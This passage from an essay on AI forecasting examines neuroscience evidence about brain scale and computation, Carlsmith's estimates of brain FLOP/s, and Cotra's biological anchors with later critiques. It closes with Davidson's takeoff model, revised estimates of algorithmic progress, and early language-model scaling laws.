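Their criticism is convincing for the minke whale, although it rests on one animal and comes from the group whose theory the whale neuron counts challenged. The figure of 3 billion for the pilot whale is a prediction, not a count. If the figure of 37 billion were correct, the number of cortical neurons could not by itself explain why humans do science and whales don't.

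### Changes peculiar to humans

Cell counts also can't show whether two brains are wired differently. Geneticists have found several genes that only humans carry. One, ARHGAP11B, increases the number of fetal brain cells that produce cortical neurons, as the scaled-up view would predict. When researchers put another, SRGAP2C, into mice, synapses (the connections between neurons) matured more slowly. That looks more like a change in how the cortex develops than an increase in its size.

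The evidence is better that humans have a special talent for learning from other people. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, and much better on tests of communication and learning by watching. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this kind of learning explains most of our success as a species, because people who copy well can build on what earlier generations worked out.

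If he is right, the comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence for scaling than Hammond supposed. Much of the gap between a chimpanzee and an engineer would come from accumulated knowledge, and the engineer's extra neurons would be needed mainly to absorb it. A language model receives much of that knowledge as text, so it may not need the social skills children use to acquire it, though this doesn't show that it could add to the knowledge.

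### One algorithm or many

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that an area becomes visual or auditory because of the signals it receives. The cortex does look broadly similar throughout, with six layers in most places. If he was right, a single learning method would be enough for very different tasks, much as engineers now train one kind of network on text, images and sound.

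Mriganka Sur's laboratory tested this by routing signals from ferrets' eyes to their auditory cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how the researchers damaged a visual centre in the midbrain of newborn animals and cut the fibres that carry sound to the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although their layout was less orderly.

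The group then trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognised lights as lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, which left the animals relying mostly on the new pathway. The ferrets lost this ability when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

*Against cortical reorganisation*, a sceptical review from 2023, accepts that the auditory cortex was handling visual signals but denies that the experiment turned it into visual cortex. Noticing a light requires only generic signal detection, and the ferrets could pass the test without using the angles of edges. The objection limits what the experiment shows, but a generic operation that works for both sight and sound is much of what Mountcastle had in mind.

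Others doubt that there is a single operation. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) that the cortex more probably has a varied set of basic operations, which different areas combine in different ways. Areas do differ physically, and neuron density varied almost fourfold within the cortex of that single minke whale. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, one algorithm might not be enough for intelligence, because the cortex works with the hippocampus, the cerebellum and other structures that have quite different designs.

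### A network that imitates one neuron

A unit in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. A cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, the branches where other cells form synapses. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can amplify one another. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) investigated how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one such cell.

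The study used a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The researchers fed the simulation random patterns of input and trained networks to predict, from the same inputs, whether the simulated neuron would fire in each millisecond. As a check, they first tested the method on a textbook "integrate and fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit copied that neuron almost perfectly.

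Imitating the realistic neuron took a network of seven layers, with 128 channels each, that looks back over a window of recent input. Given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it didn't, the network gave the first a higher score 99.1% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. It attributes most of the complexity to NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses whose effect depends on the local voltage and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough.

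An ordinary network reproduced nearly everything the simulated neuron did and ran several orders of magnitude faster, which mildly supports premise 1. But the network copied a simulation, so we can't learn from it about anything the simulation left out, such as how a cell changes as an animal learns.

The result also suggests that matching the brain would take more computation. The network had seven layers of 128 channels, or 896 in total, so counting one neuron as one artificial unit may underestimate the number of units needed by a factor of about 900. It used about 10 million parameters for a cell with 1,278 inputs, or roughly 8,000 per input. Human neurons may require even larger networks. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of a given size copy simulated human neurons less accurately than rat ones, because human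 neurons have larger dendrites and respond more steeply to combined input.

Much of that complexity came from the choice of network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a unit with a set of internal memories that fade at different speeds, and it matched the same simulated cell with about 53,000 parameters. A variant that groups neighbouring inputs into branches needed only about 8,000, or six per input. Better design cut the number of parameters more than a thousandfold in about three years, so the number of layers in the original network is a poor measure of how complicated a neuron is.

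### Simulating whole nervous systems

The roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring map is not enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour. The worm has 302 neurons, and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986, but in 2020 no model reproduced everything it does. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, connects simulated neurons and muscles to a simulated environment, so that the worm's movements change what it senses. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than the complete nervous system.

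A wiring diagram leaves out how individual neurons respond and how chemicals released outside synapses affect them. When researchers measured how neural activity spreads through living worms, their wiring diagram predicted it poorly.

Modelling the fruit fly's brain has gone better than work on the worm would suggest. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron follows the same rule. Input raises or lowers its voltage, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The model has one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse on the next cell's voltage. Everything else comes from the wiring diagram, earlier measurements and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases.

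When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 runs after the team shuffled the connection strengths. The model also predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed the prediction.

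Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions from their model and found 91% of them correct, but that figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. One experiment used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, and only 14 types made the flies extend the proboscis, so guessing "no" every time would have been right for 87% of them. The model was right for 95%, and it found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm, which would be very unlikely by chance. Without this experiment, the overall accuracy falls to 84%. The model did worst where neurons inhibit others or release slow-acting chemicals, partly because its neurons are completely silent until something stimulates them.

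Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the same neuron model for the 172,433 neurons of a fly's brain and nerve cord, and gave it a simulated body. Without any training, the simulated flies walked around obstacles and reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. Flies whose neurons had the same number of connections but different partners reached 18%. Flies that replayed the original leg commands with their senses switched off reached 2%, so a fixed sequence of leg movements does not explain the original flies' success.

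This preprint warrants caution for several reasons. The researchers wrote the rule that converts the firing of leg neurons into steps. Stronger drive on one side turns the simulated fly in the opposite direction from a real fly. Only 7 of the 15 neural pathways they tested without the simulated body behaved as they do in the animal. An odour activated 68% of the cells in the simulated fly's main learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

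Another approach is to start with a network wired like a brain and then train it, as *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) does for the fly.

The fly models suggest that a brain can do useful things even when its neurons are all modeled crudely. If so, much of the complexity that Beniaguev and colleagues found in a single cell may be unnecessary for performance. But fly neurons differ from those of the mammalian cortex, and finding the source of a smell is a modest test. A human brain also has about half a million times as many neurons as the larger fly model, and nobody has its wiring diagram, so copying one this way is not a realistic route to AI in the next few years.

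### Language models and brain scans

Researchers can also compare artificial networks with human brains. They usually scan people reading or listening to sentences, and run the same sentences through a language model. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the activity inside the model. They score the formula by how accurately it predicts brain activity for sentences that were not used to fit it, usually as a share of the highest accuracy that the noise in the scans allows.

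*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models in this way. The best models predicted nearly all the predictable variation in some datasets, and models that were better at predicting the next word generally scored higher. These results are consistent with the idea that brains and language models process language in the same way, perhaps because both are built to predict, but they don't establish it.

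Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Earlier work had randomly split the moments of a recording between fitting and testing. Brain activity changes slowly, so a test moment was often close in time to similar moments in the fitting data. With this random split, a feature that recorded only closeness in time beat the language models. With a stricter split, a sentence's length, its position in the passage and the meanings of its individual words explained most of what a trained model could predict in the dataset they studied most closely. Grammar and context added only a little.

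In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute, Schrimpf and colleagues tracked how closely language models matched the brain's language areas over the course of training. The match rose mainly while the models were learning grammar, then levelled off as their knowledge and reasoning continued to improve.

Some resemblance probably remains after these corrections, since a language model and a reader both have to represent what words mean. But it is poor evidence that the two work the same way, because many different systems can contain information about the same sentence, and a linear formula will pick up whatever they share. The argument for transformative AI is only slightly weaker if the resemblance is shallow, since it doesn't depend on machines working the way brains do.

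### How much data people and models need

The largest measured difference between people and language models is in how much language they learn from. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on a child-sized amount of text, estimated that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so this was roughly 11 trillion words. A child who hears 7 million words a year has heard less than a hundred-thousandth of that by age 12, and would need about 1.6 million years to hear it all.

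The ratio is hard to interpret because Llama 3 and a 12-year-old end up with different abilities. Llama 3 can write computer code and answer questions about law and medicine in several languages, which no 12-year-old can do. Children also learn from seeing, touching and acting on the world, and from people who respond to them. Sight can't be the whole explanation, since blind children also learn to speak. Evolution may have given children a head start, but the genome is far too small to hold trillions of words of experience, so any head start must be mostly a better way of learning.

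Part of the gap also comes from how developers train their models, since they have had plenty of text and little reason to use less of it. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, the winning entries learned from at most 100 million words and outperformed models trained on trillions, on tests that mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding. The winning entries were far from matching a child's general competence, but their results suggest that better methods can close some of the gap.

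Kokotajlo's worry about data efficiency is more serious for some kinds of work than others. In programming and mathematics, a machine can generate huge numbers of problems and check its own answers, so it can become very good even if it learns little from each one. Running a company or a long clinical trial produces little data, and produces it slowly, so a system that needs thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from three would be at a serious disadvantage.

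## Estimates of the brain's computing power and the forecasts built on them

Checking the second premise, that enough computing power is attainable, requires an estimate of how much is enough. The figure Cotra used comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), for which Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. The report estimates how many FLOP/s would let a computer do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software.

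Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, rather than the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s, a phrase he thinks has no single clear meaning. In a summary of his findings, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he compares the task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge to study is steel. A builder might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the steel's job, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

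### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing power needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. On his approach, a cell's chemistry matters to performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry.

The main signals are spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel from a neuron to its synapses and make the neurons on the other side more or less likely to fire. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

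- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second on average.
- Working out the effect of one spike at one synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP.

The low estimate assumes 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike at each synapse, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s. The high estimate assumes 10^15 synapses, 1 spike per second and 100 FLOP per spike, which gives 10^17 FLOP/s. Simple models of a spike's effect need about one FLOP, and the factor of 100 allows for complications.

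The computer also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. With about 10^11 neurons, this again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so including it roughly doubles the total at either end, a small change in a range this wide. The upper figure is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, but Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

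Carlsmith is less sure about learning, but thinks it probably fits in the same range, partly because many of the changes it involves happen more slowly than spikes. Brains also use other signals, including slow-acting chemicals, local electric fields and signals from cells that aren't neurons. He accepts that these may be important, but leaves them out of the total because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, and so should add little to the computation required.

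The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a single neuron suggests how far the estimate could be too low. Running its 10 million parameters every millisecond takes roughly 10^10 operations a second, so giving every neuron such a network would require about 10^21 FLOP/s, ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range. If operations fall in proportion to parameters, using the 8,000-parameter unit that Spieler and colleagues designed would reduce the total to around 10^18 FLOP/s, about ten times the top of the range.

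The range may also be too high. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be wasteful. The brain also had to fit in a skull, run on very little energy and evolve from earlier brains, and engineers face none of these constraints. Carlsmith finds these arguments more persuasive than those for higher numbers, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary.

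### Three other methods

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signalling when something expected does not appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain.

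Carlsmith also applied the functional method to the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If it only classified pictures, the whole brain would need just 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex clearly does much more, including some prediction and control of movement, and nobody knows how much to add for that. The functional method therefore gives estimates from 10^11 to 10^20 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith reasonably gives it less weight.

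The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for every bit the brain erases, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough. This assumption is the method's weak point, because a digital computer might need many operations to imitate a physical process that erases very few bits. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling.

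The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not vet the estimates. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, gives an example in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). The research group AI Impacts estimated that the brain passes between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 signals a second between points in its network. On the corresponding test, the best supercomputer managed 2.4 × 10^13 in 2014 and about 10^14 in 2021, both within the estimated range for the brain.

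### How much hardware that is

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. When he wrote, a V100, a specialised AI chip, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten could have supplied 10^15 for about $100,000. Supplying 10^21 FLOP/s would have taken 2,500 copies of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion. Premise 2 therefore looks secure on the central estimate, at least for running a human-level system, but very hard to satisfy on the pessimistic one.

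Carlsmith attaches several warnings to his estimates. He did not try to interview a representative sample of experts, and suspects that the ones willing to talk to him were more sympathetic than average to low estimates. A computer also needs more than FLOP/s. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so he had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. Most importantly, the estimates assume that somebody already has the right software, which may be very hard to create.

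In machine learning, creating the software means training it. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Forecasting therefore requires an estimate of the computation needed to train a human-level system, which Cotra tried to produce.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, forecast when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies were running. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected when somebody could pay for it. For the first step she used biological anchors, quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation it takes to produce a mind. Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report gives the following medians and weights.

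| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
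| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time, and that each performed on average as many FLOP/s as a nematode, a worm such as *C. elegans*. The genome anchor treats the genome as what evolution trained, so each training "example" is a whole life, lasting years.

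The three neural network anchors have most of the weight, and they multiply three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. As Karnofsky explains, Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of the brain, in case engineers' designs are less efficient than evolution's. That gives about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She estimated the number of examples from the model's size, using theory and experiments with existing networks.

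The horizon length is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that learns to run a company. Cotra's range runs from one to 10^9 subjective seconds (about 32 years), and she called this the largest uncertainty in the report. Karnofsky thinks she was too cautious here, because many long tasks break into short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by doing it repeatedly, without training on whole essays.

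Cotra then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. At these combined rates, effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year.

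Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that training a model of this size on tasks that take days, weeks or months would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. Cotra assumed that the cost would keep falling and budgets would keep rising until they covered it. Her model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050. She warned that the model was probably too optimistic about the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers would probably have found better approaches than scaling up the methods of 2020.

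### The lifetime anchor and the models that have passed it

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate and the only one that AI developers have clearly tested. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) performs 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra estimated that this much computation cost about $10 million in 2019.

She thought this estimate was suspiciously low. AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II, had already used about 10^23 FLOP, and many companies could have afforded ten times as much if that would have produced a transformative model. She also noted that manufactured objects typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. She therefore multiplied the estimate by about 1,000 to allow for the inefficiency of machine learning, which gives 10^27 FLOP. She also ruled out the lowest values, which raised the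 median to about 10^28.

Developers have since trained models with well over 10^24 FLOP. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Published estimates are about 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), which are 20 and 500 times the unadjusted anchor. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030.

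GPT-4 and Grok 4 were not AGI, so the amount of computation a brain does in a lifetime is not enough to produce AGI with the methods their developers used. Cotra expected this. Her adjusted figure of 10^28 FLOP may also have been too low. It assumes 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to include the improvement in algorithms since then. If that improvement was threefold a year, as a recent estimate suggests, Grok 4's training was equivalent to 5 × 10^26 × 3^5, or about 10^29 FLOP, with 2020 methods. Either ten times the adjusted anchor is still not enough, or the measured gains in algorithms overstate progress towards AGI. The other anchors start at 10^32 FLOP, so Grok 4 doesn't count against them.

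Byrnes thinks this kind of test misses an important possibility. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks and that researchers will eventually discover it, though he doesn't fully believe either assumption. In that case, the failure of existing models to reach AGI at 10^24 FLOP would be no evidence against the anchor, because researchers can't run the algorithm until they discover it.

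Byrnes also objects to the thousandfold penalty. Carlsmith's conversion of neurons into FLOP already includes the inefficiency of computers. Performing 10^15 FLOP/s takes perhaps 200 kilowatts on existing hardware, which is 10,000 times as much power as the brain's 20 watts. Adding another factor of 1,000 counts the same disadvantage twice. Byrnes expects the right factor to be well below one, because engineers who understood what a group of neurons was for could often replace it with something simpler. He gives the example of 30 neurons that only produce a steady rhythm, which a programmer could reproduce with one line of code for a sine wave.

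On these assumptions, Byrnes considers it plausible that training would cost under $10 million and that developers could reach AGI less than ten years after understanding the algorithm. The double-counting objection is a good one if engineers copy the brain's way of learning, but much weaker if they don't, because ordinary neural networks need far more data than people. His scenario also makes the lifetime anchor useless for predicting when AGI will arrive, because the computing power would have been affordable since about 2019 and the date would depend entirely on when somebody discovered the algorithm.

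### The dispute over using biology at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected Cotra's whole method. He argued that evolution and engineers use resources so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one will need from how much the other needed. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. No amount of extra money and materials would have let engineers in 1850 build a jet airliner, and once the necessary ideas existed, the cost of building one was unrelated to the energy evolution used to produce birds.

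He added that forecasts of this kind have a poor record. He cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that predictions of AGI always put it about 30 years away, as Cotra's median of 2050 did when she wrote. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that the comparison with earlier forecasts does little to undermine the report. Later forecasts support Karnofsky on this point. Under Platt's law they would have stayed 30 years out, but Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and many forecasters now give earlier dates.

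Karnofsky's main defence, in another post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that the method is useful for setting limits, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms. Training one enormous model by brute force is a crude way to make transformative AI, so the date at which it becomes affordable sets a rough upper limit on how long we might have to wait. He regards the evolution anchor as very conservative, because training adjusts a network much more efficiently than natural selection adjusts a species.

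This is a better use of the anchors than treating any of them as an estimate, but the limit is less firm than it looks. Cotra counted only the computation that animals' nervous systems performed. Those animals also had a planet to live on, and a developer repeating the process would need some substitute, which might take a lot of computation to simulate. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described also weakens the limit. If human intelligence required extraordinary luck, repeating evolution's search could take much more computation than the one successful run we know of.

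Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't favour later dates. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better while they waited for it. If the anchors are uninformative, the date becomes more uncertain in both directions, so his argument gives little support for dismissing the possibility of AGI soon.

### Davidson's revision

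In Cotra's model, a transformative system arrives when one training run is large enough. Before that, less capable systems would do useful work, including AI research. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, built a model that includes this feedback, in which AI systems speed up AI research.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train a system that could readily do all cognitive tasks than one that could readily do 20% of them, with tasks weighted by economic value. His best guess was 10,000 times as much. His full report then simulated how spending, hardware and algorithms would respond as AI took over more of the work. The median time to cross the gap was three years, which implies that effective compute would grow about 20-fold a year, roughly eight times the rate from Cotra's assumptions.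 Growth is faster in the simulation because AI attracts more investment and helps to improve chips and algorithms.

The feedback brought the median date for AGI forward from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander's retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The change is fairly modest because most of the wait in Davidson's model comes before AI can do enough research to make much difference. The three-year figure depends heavily on the factor of 10,000, which is a judgement with little direct evidence behind it.

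### What the forecasts got wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with what had happened since 2020, using data from Epoch AI, and most of his criticisms apply to Cotra as well. As Alexander presents Crox's table, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year. Training runs used 3.6 times as much computation each year, and better algorithms made each unit of it 3.0 times as productive. The two forecasts had expected growth of about 3.6-fold from both sources together. (This is higher than the 2.5-fold that Cotra assumed for later years, probably because she expected spending to rise unusually fast until 2025.)

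Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed improvement of about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's figure was about 200%. This difference accounts for a factor of 2.3 in the total shortfall of about three. The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, but they ignored that developers were also making training runs longer.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI. They measured how much training compute later networks needed to classify images as well as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less. The requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly than they would on a transformative system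 that nobody had yet built.

Her reasoning was sensible, but later research found that the rate of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and the study had measured an easy one, matching a network from 2012. She had acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Even without her downward adjustment, the study's rate was only about a third of the one Epoch AI later measured.

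The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had suspected a problem of this kind. He argued that the elaborate model depended on a few guessed parameters, and above all on the assumption that computation would go on getting cheaper. A simplified calculation suggests that he was right about the structure. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's middle anchor is near 10^35, a trillion times more. The time needed to close that gap depends on the yearly growth in effective compute:

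| Growth per year | Time to grow a trillionfold | Extra time if the target is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 years | 7.5 years |
| 3.6-fold | 22 years | 5.4 years |
| 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2.9 years |

Counting from 2020, the first row gives Cotra's date of 2050 and the last gives 2032. Raising the target a thousandfold makes less difference than changing the growth rate, so the choice of anchor mattered less than it seemed. Alexander similarly reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates. The parameter Cotra got wrong was algorithmic progress. Nostalgebraist had mentioned it only in passing and had concentrated on hardware prices, where her assumptions held up well.

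Alexander also believes the evidence now rules out the shortest horizons, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But this confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped, with the length of the tasks the finished model can do. Language models spend most of their early training predicting the next word, where feedback is immediate, yet they can complete some work that takes a person hours. If anything, that supports Karnofsky's view that long tasks don't always require long and expensive training.

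When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion among people who follow AI, but those people have been watching the same trends, so the match is weak confirmation. The 2030 date assumes that rapid growth will continue until then, and that algorithms that save compute on today's tests will save as much on the way to AGI. Cotra's reason for doubting the second assumption is still somewhat persuasive, even though her number was wrong.

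The original and corrected dates both fall well before the 2080s, so the error hardly affects the claim that transformative AI is plausible within a lifetime. It matters a great deal for the claim that such AI is a few years away, and the model was least reliable on that question. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the one Crox calculated. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified a likely cause before the retrospective. The model used a wide range of possible values for the training requirement but single fixed values for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve, so it left out much of the uncertainty about the quantities that turned out to matter most.

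## Training experiments: how performance changes with scale

Forecasts based on biological anchors assume that a large enough training run would produce a transformative system. Their underlying premise, that more computing power reliably increases capability, is easier to test than most of the argument because researchers can train the same kind of model at many sizes and measure what changes.

Before most of these experiments, the evidence for this idea was mainly historical. In a short 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued that AI researchers kept making the mistake of building human knowledge into their programs. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, those programs lost to general methods of search and learning that improved as computers got faster. Sutton reported no experiments, chose his examples in hindsight, and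 didn't estimate how much a given amount of computing power improves performance.

Such measurements predate the essay. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces them to 1993 work on simple learning systems, and dates the modern era from a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and colleagues. These studies often found power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by ten always changes another by the same percentage.

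### The first scaling laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all modern language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The researchers measured the models' cross-entropy loss on text held back from training. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens.

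The loss fell as a power law in model size, data and training compute, as long as the other two factors did not limit performance. When the researchers used compute as efficiently as they could, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, so each doubling of compute lowered it by about 3.4%. This relationship held over a hundred-millionfold range of compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off, but warned that it must do so before the loss reached zero.

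OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the study. Its loss stayed close to the trend. People were more surprised that GPT-3 could often do a new task, such as translating a sentence or correcting grammar, from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen drew a bold conclusion from this in a 2020 essay, "The Scaling Hypothesis". He suggested that once researchers have a design that scales well, they can train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way for the network to keep reducing its error. On this view, intelligence can come from scaling alone, without special modules. This claim goes well beyond the experiments, which had measured only how well models predict text.

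### Chinchilla and the formula

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers mostly followed this advice, and for two years they trained very large models on relatively little data.

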